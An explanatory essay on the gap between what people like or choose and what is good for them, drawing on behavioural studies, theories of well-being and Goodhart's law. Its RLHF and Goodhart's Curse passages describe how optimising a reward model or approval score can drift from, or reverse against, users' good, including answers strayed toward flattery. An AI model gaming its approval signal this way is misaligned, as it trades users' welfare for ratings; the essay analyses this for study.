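# What people like and what is good for them, and why strong optimisation widens the gap

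## What is being compared, and what is the claim?

What people like is mostly good for them. They enjoy food when they are hungry, and they go back to the plumber who fixed the leak. But the match isn't perfect, and this matters more once somebody builds a system to increase a measure of what people like, such as a feed that ranks posts by clicks or a chatbot trained on users' ratings. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers have worried that as such a system gets better at winning approval, it turns a small mismatch into a large one. Whether it does depends a good deal on which things are being compared.

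### The host and the crisps

A host puts out a bowl of crisps at a party, and one guest sits down beside it and empties it without much noticing. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and keeps refilling the bowl. The guest may really want more, or may be hoping that the bowl will end up on another table. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of online platforms.

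Liking is how much the guest enjoys the crisps while eating them. It is probably high for the first handful and much lower by the fortieth crisp. Wanting is the drive to reach for the next one. It can persist when liking fades, so the guest may keep eating long after the crisps have stopped being enjoyable.

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer, such as a guest's answer when the host asks. A guest who says "Lovely, thank you" may just be polite. The answer may also depend on when the host asks. A guest who asked for salad the day before can still say yes to crisps when the bowl is within reach.

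The host in the story never asks the guest, and relies instead on revealed preference, the economists' term for the preferences that a person's choices imply if taken at face value. The guest could have stopped eating and did not, so the host infers that the guest prefers more crisps to no more. This inference is easy to make and avoids the problem of polite or careless answers. It fails when the choice came from impulse or inattention, and a well-meaning host who acts on it then makes things worse.

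Reflective endorsement is what the guest would approve of after informed and careful thought. The next morning, knowing how many crisps they ate and how the night went, the guest might decide that two handfuls would have been about right. Or they might decide that it was a party and they would do the same again, since reflection does not always favour restraint. Nobody observes reflective endorsement directly. What the guest says at breakfast is still a stated preference, though a better informed one.

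The last of these is welfare, meaning what is good for the guest. Theories disagree about what welfare is, and on some of them a person's considered approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of the forward-looking, thoughtful self as the person's actual preferences and judge a platform by those. This is sensible for a model, but it settles by definition a question that philosophers dispute, so reflective endorsement and welfare stay separate here.

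How much these six differ depends on the item and the person. The same host could refill a bowl of salad all evening without doing any harm, and some guests can sit next to crisps and forget about them. It is therefore too crude to start from the idea that people choose badly.

### Score, good and error

Suppose the host keeps a tally of what gets eaten and plans the next party by it. The tally is an approval score, written L: the measured signal that a system is there to raise, whether a rating, a click or time spent. What the score is meant to stand for is the good, G, on whichever account of welfare is under discussion. The difference between them is the error, e, so that

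L = G + e.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same equation with different letters. In one of its examples, the goal is to be a good scientist and the measure is the number of citations.

The equation is true by definition, because e is defined as L minus G. The assumptions are claims about how e behaves, such as that it averages to zero, is unrelated to G, or is never very large. The value of e also depends on the theory of welfare. Someone who thinks that getting what you choose is what is good for you will find no error in the host's tally.

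Crisps eaten and good done to a guest are also measured in different units, so we have to rescale the score before subtracting one from the other. A natural choice is to rescale it so that, over ordinary options, the two have the same average and one more unit of good goes with one more unit of score on average. The size of the gap between L and G depends on this choice, but whether G goes up or down as the host pursues the tally does not, because picking the highest score uses only the ranking.

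The standard deviation of a quantity is its typical distance from its average. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together along a straight line. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that if the error is unrelated to the good, and its standard deviation is ε times that of the good, the correlation between score and good is 1/√(1 + ε²). When the error's standard deviation is half that of the good, the correlation is about 0.89, which most fields would consider excellent. But correlation summarises the whole range of options, including bad and middling ones, while a system that seeks high scores concentrates on the top of that range.

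That end is the tail of the distribution. A normal (bell-shaped) curve has a thin tail. A value more than three standard deviations above the average turns up about once in 740 draws, and a value more than six above turns up about once in a billion. Extreme values are far more common when the tail is heavy. Under a power law with exponent 2, a standard heavy-tailed curve, values twice as far out are only four times as rare.

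### What optimisation pressure is

Here, an optimiser is any process that picks or shapes options to get a high score. Examples include a ranking algorithm and a host who buys more of whatever went fastest. An optimiser doesn't need intentions or any information about G.

The simplest optimiser draws N options at random and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 1 there is no selection, and the guest gets a random snack. With N = 10 the host tries ten snacks and serves the one that was eaten fastest. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the process selects, and here it increases with N. If scores follow a normal curve, the best of 10 averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each further increase of the same size takes many more draws than the one before.

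AI developers use this procedure, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* calls best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers to a question, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Even with n = 4, best-of-n sampling significantly increased how often people preferred the answers from OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions.

OpenAI measures the pressure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far the probability distribution of the model's answers after selection has moved from the distribution before it. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or roughly the logarithm of n. A divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 draws per question. For more than light pressure, developers usually train the model itself.

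The standard form of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the first model until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. Most versions include a KL penalty, a charge for straying from the model's starting behaviour, so that training maximises

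L − β × (KL divergence from the starting model),

with β as the price per unit of straying. The charge limits how much pressure the training applies. It is the same for an answer that strays by being more accurate as for one that strays by being more flattering.

In RLHF, the reward model can mispredict what people prefer, and what people prefer may not be good for them. OpenAI acknowledges the second problem and sets it aside. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a much-used experimental study, does something similar by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. This is a reasonable choice because it gives engineers a true objective they can compute. But as a result, much of the careful measurement concerns the first problem, while the host's mistake is an example of the second.

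### Goodhart's law

This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began targeting the quantity of money to control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned post on a central-banking blog written in the first person as Goodhart, reports that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst in the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference and published the papers in 1976, lists his "Problems of Monetary Management" as the law's first appearance.

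Goodhart's original remark was partly a joke. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes an interview for a book in which he said that he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for his serious articles. The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She adapted it from a sentence Keith Hoskin had written the year before.

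Quotations of Goodhart's law lose two features of the original. First, in Goodhart's cases, banks and officials changed what they did once the number counted. In the draw-N procedure nobody reacts, so whatever goes wrong comes from selection alone. Second, both famous sentences predict that the measure, L, will become a worse guide to G, but leave open whether there will be less G.

### Three strengths of the claim

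"Optimising for approval widens the gap" can mean at least three things, which we can distinguish using made-up figures. Suppose L and G both average zero when there is no selection.

| | Light pressure | Medium pressure | Heavy pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval score L | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| G, if only the gap widens | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| G, if it stops rising | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| G, if it falls | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

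(1) The gap between L and G grows as optimisation pressure increases, but G still rises. The guest benefits more than before, though less than one would infer from the tally.

(2) G stops rising. Further effort raises the tally and does nothing for the guest.

(3) G falls. Somewhere there is a reversal, a point past which a higher approval score brings less good.

These call for different actions. If only (1) holds and the host has nothing but the score to go by, the host should keep picking the top-scoring snack but discount the tally. Under (2), carrying on wastes effort. Under (3), the host has to stop in time, and so needs some way to tell where the reversal is. Even under (3), "harm" needs a baseline. In the bottom row, heavy pressure leaves the guest worse off than medium pressure does, but still slightly better off than no selection.

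The formal literature makes similar distinctions but defines them slightly differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case and use "strong" only when the goal falls to its minimum, a more severe outcome than (3). In the benign case, the expected good keeps rising even though the correlation between score and good falls to zero among the very highest scorers, so a vanishing correlation is not enough to establish (2).

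Many statements of the claim shift from (1) to (3). El-Mhamdi and Hoang open with Strathern's sentence and take the law to mean that optimising a proxy might cause harm, though they then prove that this depends on the tail of the error. A lecture that accompanies the RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* quotes Goodhart's remark about collapsing regularities, then describes a true objective that improves early in training and later gets worse. *Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay, defines a Goodhart effect by movement past the best point. These descriptions are fine where someone has observed a fall, but it is a mistake to treat an argument for (1) as if it established (3).

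*Goodhart's Curse*, an essay on a term that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined, mostly argues that a powerful optimiser will seek out the places where the score overestimates the good and magnify any flaw in the score. But it concedes near the end that if score and good follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, choosing the highest score is still the best strategy and will probably bring a very high amount of good. It adds that nobody has yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

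The gap would widen under any of (1), (2) and (3), so observing that it widens does not distinguish between them. Telling them apart requires measuring G separately from L, at more than one level of pressure.

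## How often do people like, choose and endorse different things?

The gap between score and good exists before any optimisation. Psychologists and economists have measured parts of it, though none could measure G itself. They compared two things the same person said, did or felt, such as a plan and the later choice, and counted how often the two differed.

### Choices and expected happiness

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) gave hypothetical choices to about 2,700 Americans, who were people in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, students at Cornell and a national telephone sample. One scenario compared a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night with a similar job paying $140,000 that allowed about 6 hours. Respondents said which option they would choose and which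 would make them happier. The two answers matched about 83% of the time, but the rate ranged from well below half to above 95%, depending on the scenario, the people and the wording.

In the job scenario, people were more likely to choose the money than to expect it to make them happier. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status all helped explain choices that expected happiness did not. Someone who takes the better-paid job with less sleep for their children's sake has made a mistake only if welfare consists only of their own happiness. Part of the 17% is therefore error on some theories of welfare but not on others.

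The 83% figure could be too high or too low for daily life. Both answers are stated preferences from the same person in the same survey, and that person may have wanted them to agree, which would make the figure too high. It could be too low because the researchers built the scenarios around trade-offs, and most everyday choices, such as whether to have a leak fixed, are easier.

### Choosing for now and choosing for later

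In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam, and asked each person which snack they would want at a set time a week later. The options were apples, bananas, crisps, coated nuts and two kinds of chocolate bar. A week later, the researchers returned and let everyone choose again. The analysis covers 200 people in four groups of 50, which differed in whether they made each choice just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most were hungry.

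In advance, 99 of the 200 people asked for fruit. When the snacks arrived, about 70 of those 99 took something unhealthy instead. Of the 101 who had asked for an unhealthy snack, only about five switched to fruit. The share of unhealthy snacks therefore rose from about half to about 83%. More than a third of the people switched, nearly all of them from fruit to an unhealthy snack.

People's advance choices depended on how hungry they were when asked, which is a reason to doubt that those choices were the considered ones. Among people who would get their snack after lunch, 26% asked for an unhealthy one if they had just eaten when they were asked, and 44% did if they were hungry. Their hunger at the time should not have mattered, because it does little to predict what they will want after lunch the following week.

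Failure to predict future hunger doesn't explain the main switch, though. One group made both choices late in the afternoon, so they could judge what they would want from their present appetite. Few of them asked for fruit in advance, and 82% of those who did changed their minds. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, because both ask their future selves for restraint they won't practise now.

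Economists call this present bias. In the standard model, a person counts whatever happens now in full and multiplies everything later by a factor β below 1:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

Here uₜ is the benefit t periods from now, and δ is an ordinary discount for each period of waiting. Read and van Leeuwen give an example with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. A healthy option brings a benefit of 25 in the period when the person gets it and 200 in the next, while an unhealthy one brings 100 in each. Someone who chooses in the period when they get the option values the healthy one at 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the unhealthy one at 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, so they choose the unhealthy one. Someone who chooses a period earlier halves all the benefits, which makes the healthy option worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100, so they choose the healthy one.

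If the good is the plain sum of the benefits, the choice made on the spot yields 200 when 225 was available, a loss of about a ninth. So people can often choose the worse option and still lose little each time. But equating the good with the plain sum is an assumption from outside the model, and it favours what people prefer when they plan over what they prefer when they eat.

Read et al. (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, ran a similar test with films and lottery tickets. According to a popular account quoted in The Washington Times' *Spinach films* (2010), people picked three films out of 24, watching one straight away and the others two and four days later; most included *Schindler's List*, but most did not pick it for the first day. Read et al. predicted and found that people who chose the whole series at once took more highbrow films than people who chose one at a time. They leave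 open which procedure comes closer to what people really want.

The effect is much smaller in ordinary film rentals. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) analysed four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to its customers. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals. Each customer kept a ranked list of films to receive and could hold three at a time without late fees. The list recorded what customers chose for later, and the order in which they returned the films was a rough guide to what they chose to watch in the moment. The researchers scored each film by how far people felt they should watch it rather than wanted to.

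They then looked at 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other. Customers returned the second film before the first 13.3% of the time when the first was the worthier of the two, and 11.3% of the time when it was the less worthy. The researchers estimate that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

Milkman and colleagues consider the two-point difference an underestimate, because customers had sometimes returned the first film in a pair before the second arrived. It is still much smaller than the Amsterdam result. Of the customers with enough rentals to analyse individually, only 55% tended to delay the worthier films, compared with about half expected by chance. The delay also shrank as customers gained experience with the service. Part of the contrast with Amsterdam is probably due to hunger,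 and part to these customers having chosen every film on their list themselves.

Gym contracts let researchers compare what people pay for with what they use. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit, and missed about $600 in savings over their membership.

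Read as a revealed preference, the members' choice of contract suggests that they value frequent exercise, but their attendance suggests that they do not. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that members were overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency, and Milkman and colleagues count the study among the field evidence for present bias. A more charitable reading is that some members deliberately chose the flat fee so that each extra visit would be free and they would feel pushed to go. In that case, the contract was a sensible idea that did not work very well.

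### Wanting without liking

In all these cases people probably enjoyed what they picked, at least briefly. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, study cases where people may not enjoy what they choose. Their 2024 review, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, covers the evidence since they proposed their theory in 1993.

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced the pleasure of food and drugs. To test this, Berridge and his collaborators needed a measure of liking that did not depend on how hard an animal would work for a reward, so they used facial expressions. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

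Researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. So the rats still liked sugar but no longer wanted it. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more eagerly but showed no more liking when they got it.

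In one experiment, researchers stimulated a part of the brain called the amygdala whenever a rat encountered an electrified rod. Normal rats avoid such a rod after one or two shocks. The stimulated rats kept coming back to touch it, and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the shocks still hurt.

Results in people are similar. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward but not how much they say they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, give normal ratings to milkshakes even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. Up to 45% of such patients may develop strong new urges when treated with drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors, and these urges sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating.

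In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They reported no effect from either and insisted that both were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. Their button presses showed something about what drove them, but nothing about what they enjoyed or thought worth having.

Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction builds on this separation. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive to cues such as the sight of a syringe. Wanting then grows, while liking may fall or stay the same. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

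Some critics of the theory think that people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and distress. Others put more weight on habit, or argue that addicted people are making choices much like any others. The theory's inventors wrote the 2024 review to defend it, so its assessment of these rival explanations needs some discounting. But most of this dispute is about what causes addiction, and the evidence that wanting and liking can separate does not depend on which explanation is right.

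It is much less clear how often wanting and liking separate in ordinary life, and for most people and most snacks, wanting is probably a fair guide to liking. The experiments used brain damage, electrodes and drugs, and even among drug users strong effects are far from universal. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that under 4% of people prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. They also report brain-imaging evidence of a similar pattern in some compulsive gamblers and binge eaters, also a minority.

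### Felt and remembered experience

Even what people like is hard to determine, because they may remember an experience differently from how it felt. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson, Schreiber and Redelmeier (1993) asked 32 men to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began with the same 60 seconds and continued for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which is still unpleasant but less so. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 men chose the longer one, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more.

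Kahneman and his co-authors explain this by proposing that people judge a past experience largely by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Their sample of 32 men was small, but Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) found a similar pattern in a randomised trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. Patients whose doctors added a milder stretch at the end remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant.

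Most ratings are judgments from memory. A guest who rates a party the next day is rating what they remember, so a good last half hour can make up for an otherwise dull evening. People might reasonably care about their memories, which they live with for longer than the event itself, so rating this way isn't simply a mistake.

### What people say

If choices mislead, one remedy is to ask people instead. Economists long distrusted this because people often don't do what they say they will, a discrepancy known as hypothetical bias. A survey answer commits them to nothing, and they can easily overlook things that will matter when they actually choose. People also like to look good, to an interviewer or to themselves. After elections, for example, the share of people who tell surveys they voted is typically higher than the actual turnout. In Read and van Leeuwen's Amsterdam study, many people felt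 they ought to take the snack they had first named. To convince them that nobody was checking, the researchers showed them a list with only people's names on it.

Stated preferences are still informative. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, cite several studies in which carefully designed questions predicted what people later did. They also point out that choice data can leave the reason for a choice unclear. If people in poor health retire earlier, their health may be the reason, or people who fall ill may differ in other ways, such as how much they enjoy leisure.

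Their solution is to use survey answers to sort people into types, without taking the answers at face value. One job-seeker says there is a 90% chance that they would accept a job, whatever the wage. Another says 90% if the wage is high and 10% if not. Both may be exaggerating, but they clearly differ in how much pay matters to them. The researcher groups people who gave the same answers, looks within each group at what those with a given attribute actually did, and averages over the groups by their share of the population:

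μ(x) = ∫ E[D | X = x, P = p] dF(p).

D is the actual decision (1 or 0), X is the attribute (such as health), P is a person's set of answers, and F is how those answers are distributed in the population. The result, μ(x), is the share of people who would make the decision if everyone had attribute x. The method works even if people misreport, provided their answers capture the hidden traits that affect both the attribute and the decision. When the survey and the choices come from different samples of people, it gives a range instead of a single figure.

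Méango and colleagues try this on the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey of older people. In 2016, some respondents under 65 estimated their chances of working two years later if their health were good or poor, and in 2018 the survey recorded what had happened. Based on the stated answers, poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The estimate from actual choices was smaller, and the combined estimate was close to it. Hypothetical bias therefore seems to have been a bigger problem here than hidden differences between people. Even the better estimate only describes behaviour, not whether retiring was good for people.

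### The starting correlation

It is possible to turn rates of agreement into a rough correlation between L and G. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the chance that they rank two randomly chosen options in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The 83% agreement in the survey by Benjamin and colleagues corresponds to a correlation of about 0.86, close to the 0.89 that results when the error's standard deviation is half that of the good. The match is only suggestive, because the survey compared hypothetical choices with predicted happiness, neither of which is L or G.

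In Amsterdam, about 63% of people stayed in the category they had chosen in advance. If we treat the advance choice as a proxy for what is good for people, the same formula gives a correlation of about 0.4. This estimate is cruder still, because the formula assumes that neither measure is skewed towards one kind of option, and people choosing on the spot heavily favoured the unhealthy snacks.

A starting correlation of 0.8 or more seems reasonable for most everyday choices, particularly those people make often and whose results they soon see. It is probably even higher across all the options people could choose from, because most of these are plainly bad and nobody picks them. It is lower for choices that involve temptation, habit or self-image, perhaps by half for a hungry person near a bowl of crisps. These are averages, and for someone with a gambling problem, the correlation between how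 much they bet and how much good it does them may well be negative.

The direction of the error matters as well as its size. In Amsterdam, about 70 people switched one way and five the other. Random mistakes would cancel out in a tally over many guests, but when the error is this one-sided, counting more people makes the tally more precise without bringing it any closer to what is good for people.

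## Can something be good for people if they do not prefer it?

Read and van Leeuwen counted the people in Amsterdam who switched from fruit to an unhealthy snack, but their count doesn't show whether switching made those people worse off. That depends on what is good for a person, which philosophers have long disagreed about.

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorted theories of well-being into three families, which most philosophers still use. Hedonists think that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists think it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them.

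These theories are about what is good in itself. Clean water, for example, makes people better off only through what it leads to, as Heathwood notes in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*. Everybody can therefore agree that a filling may be good for a patient who would rather avoid the dentist. The dispute is over whether anything can be good in itself for a person who does not want it. The answer greatly affects the size of the error, e, though there is some error on every theory except one.

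### Getting what one wants

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi defended a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that the final test of what is good or bad for a person can only be that person's own wants and preferences. In *Individual preferences and social justice*, De Vita considers this principle still immensely influential in welfare economics.

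Harsanyi argued partly that the alternatives are worse. The philosopher G. E. Moore had measured welfare in "mental states of intrinsic worth", such as those that come with friendship or the enjoyment of art. Harsanyi replied that people plainly want other things too, that it is hard to see how anyone could prove they should not, and that the criteria for identifying the worthy states were extremely unclear.

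Harsanyi rejected taking people's choices at face value. He separated the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. His later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he mistakenly believes it works better than A. Harsanyi thinks Ron's informed preference is for A, because Ron would ask for it if he knew the medical facts. Harsanyi also refuses to count compulsive hand-washing, or tastes that people talk themselves into because they are fashionable.

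Even Harsanyi's theory, the leading anti-paternalist one, therefore leaves a gap between what people like and what is good for them when they choose in ignorance, in haste or under strong emotion. It requires only that the standard for correcting a person's choice come from that person's own preferences.

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a simpler theory that uses the desires people actually have. A person's welfare over a life is

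W = (total intensity of satisfied desires) − (total intensity of frustrated desires).

In Heathwood's theory, satisfying a desire benefits someone only if they want the thing for its own sake and still want it when they get it. Critics object that satisfying some defective desires does people no good. One of their examples is a thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river. Heathwood replies that the drink itself benefits him, but the illness afterwards frustrates so many of his desires that he would have been better off thirsty. The theory therefore implies that drinking the water was bad for him overall, as the critics believe. It also implies that someone who buys a gadget after watching late-night advertising gets no benefit from it if they no longer want it when it arrives. If the buyer remains pleased with the gadget, Heathwood accepts that it was a benefit, however the desire arose.

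The philosopher John Rawls imagined a harder case, a man whose only wish is to count blades of grass. Heathwood thinks the man is well off if he gets to count them. His life lacks other things we value, such as achievement, and Heathwood suggests that we mistake this for a lack of welfare. On this view, two equally contented twins in a dentist's waiting room are doing equally well, though one is listening to Mozart and the other to the piped music. This is less convincing for a whole life than for an hour in a waiting room, since parents who wanted their son to do more than count grass would probably say they wanted it for his sake.

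Heathwood himself suspects that the simple theory is false, for a different reason, which he illustrates with an example from Parfit. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a fatal disease and strongly wanting them to recover. The stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. It would be odd to say that Parfit's life went better as a result.

On Heathwood's theory, nothing is good in itself for people who do not want it. People can still choose badly, because their welfare depends on the total satisfaction of their desires over a whole life, while a choice reflects only what they want at the time. A guest who keeps eating crisps may satisfy a weak desire but frustrate several stronger ones later that night.

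### A drug that nobody enjoys

Judging a life by adding up its satisfied desires creates another problem, because it can count a change as an improvement even when the person would refuse it. Parfit imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug, so that they wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. Going without one would hurt, but Parfit provides a lifetime's supply. Most people would refuse, and would regret the addiction if he went ahead anyway.

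Suppose, using invented figures, that the addict's morning desire for the drug has an intensity of 10, the wish not to be an addict has an intensity of 3, and each counts once a day. A summative theory counts every desire, so the drug brings the addict 10 − 3 = 7 units of welfare a day, or over 2,500 a year. A global theory counts only desires about one's life, or some part of it, as a whole. This excludes the morning desire, so the addict loses 3 units a day. If a supplier measured success by doses taken, a higher score would mean more welfare on the summative theory, but on the global theory the arrangement would be harmful from the first morning.

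Parfit prefers the global theory. He considers fixing the summative theory by ignoring any desire that the person would rather not have, but finds that this fails for pain. Someone in agony strongly desires it to end, and would rather not have this desire. If the desire did not count, the theory would imply that their agony was not bad for them.

In his guide, Heathwood doubts that the drug case makes sense. He finds it hard to imagine someone who strongly wants an injection, knows they are getting it and goes on wanting it, yet feels no pleasure. If the injection is pleasant, the addict resembles someone who looks forward to coffee every morning. He also questions whether the global preference should take priority. A strict religious upbringing may leave someone with a lasting wish to avoid harmless pleasures, and they would not obviously be better off without those pleasures.

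The cocaine users who kept pressing a button for a dose they called worthless make Parfit's case easier to imagine, though they would hardly have said they wanted the dose. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood distinguishes two senses of wanting something, merely being disposed to pursue it and being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that only genuine attraction matters for welfare. This would exclude the button presses and perhaps Parfit's drug. Even if welfare consists in getting what one wants, a click or a purchase can then be misleading, because it may show only the disposition.

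The Amsterdam snack choices involve a milder conflict between a plan and a craving. The craving was for something pleasant, so a summative count might well favour the chocolate.

### Pleasure and the experience machine

For hedonists, G is the balance of pleasure over pain across a life. If someone could measure both accurately as they happened and add up the balance over the years, that score would equal G, and e would be zero. Scores based on choices or memories might not equal G. A hedonist has to say that the volunteers who chose to repeat the longer cold-water trial made a mistake, unless the better memory made up for the extra pain.

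Parfit reports an argument that has persuaded many hedonists. They think that knowledge and an awareness of beauty would do a person no good if that person got no enjoyment from them and had no wish for them to continue. They conclude that enjoyment is what matters.

It is less clear what pleasure is. Quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy do not feel alike. Parfit suggests that their common feature is that people want these experiences while having them. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to being comfortable and confused. On Parfit's version of hedonism, the clear and painful state was better for Freud because he preferred it. This brings hedonism close to a desire theory. Heathwood (2006) argues in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that the most plausible versions of hedonism and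 desire theory are the same theory.

Critics mainly object that hedonists count only what people experience. Harsanyi wrote that people want real success and real affection, even if an illusion would feel exactly the same. Hare wrote in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism* that people who cheat him harm him even if he never finds out, because he very much wants not to be cheated.

Robert Nozick gave the best-known form of this objection in 1974. He imagined that scientists could float you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You would choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you would believe they were real. Nozick thought we would refuse, because we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

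But people may refuse because they would have to give up the life they have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in such a machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. When he told them nothing about their real life, about half chose to stay. Nearly nine in ten chose to stay when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and about half did even when told they were really rich artists in Monaco. In 2014 the philosopher Dan Weijers reported that over 80% of his participants refused an offer like Nozick's. When he asked instead what would be best for a stranger who had already spent about half their life in a machine, a small majority chose the machine.

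Status quo bias, a preference for what one already has, therefore seems to explain a good part of the reaction to Nozick's story, though probably not all of it. About half of De Brigard's participants would have left a pleasant illusion for a reality they knew nothing about. Surveys like these cannot refute hedonism, because they measure what people prefer or judge best, and hedonists already accept that people can be wrong about what is good for them.

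### Goods that leave people cold

Parfit's example of an objective list counts moral goodness, knowledge, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty as good, and being deceived, manipulated or betrayed as bad. Such a list is supported by cases of people whose preferences would be strange even if they were fully informed. In Parfit's version of the grass-counter example, the man knows that he could make great progress in mathematics but still prefers to count blades of grass. Another man would most like to spend his life secretly causing other people as much pain as he can. An objective-list theorist can say that these lives are bad for the men who lead them, which is hard for a desire theorist to say.

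The gap can then be any size. Someone could approve of their life completely, after any amount of reflection, and still be badly off. Approval would be evidence about G only to the extent that people happen to want what is on the list. Heathwood points out that they mostly do, so for most actual people the rival theories give the same answer about how well life is going, which is why philosophers use invented cases like the grass counter to separate them.

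The main objection is that a person may not care about a listed good. If someone had knowledge and healthy children but neither enjoyed nor wanted them, it would be strange to tell them they were doing well. Heathwood quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who held that what is valuable for a person must be something they would find attractive to some degree, at least if they were rational and aware.

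Parfit ends with a possible compromise, in which people need both the worthwhile activity and the desire to be engaged in it. He gives no formula, but one could represent the idea roughly as a product,

G = v × w,

where v is how worthwhile the activity is and w is how strongly the person wants to be engaged in it. Doubling w doubles G when v is high and achieves nothing when v is zero. According to *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, theories of this type appeal to many philosophers because they avoid both the defective desires and the coldness. But someone still has to work out v, and Harsanyi's complaint about unclear criteria applies here as much as it did to Moore.

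### Wants that shrink to fit

What people want can depend on what they can get. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, Jon Elster asks how the fox's not wanting the grapes could justify keeping them from him, when he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. If people lower their hopes to match what they can get, a satisfaction score can rise while their circumstances stay the same.

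Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum argued that satisfaction is a poor measure of deprived people's welfare. Sen cited a 1944 survey from near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but only about one in forty widows described their health as poor or indifferent. A relief agency relying on these answers would have sent its doctors to the widowers, although Sen regarded the widows as more deprived.

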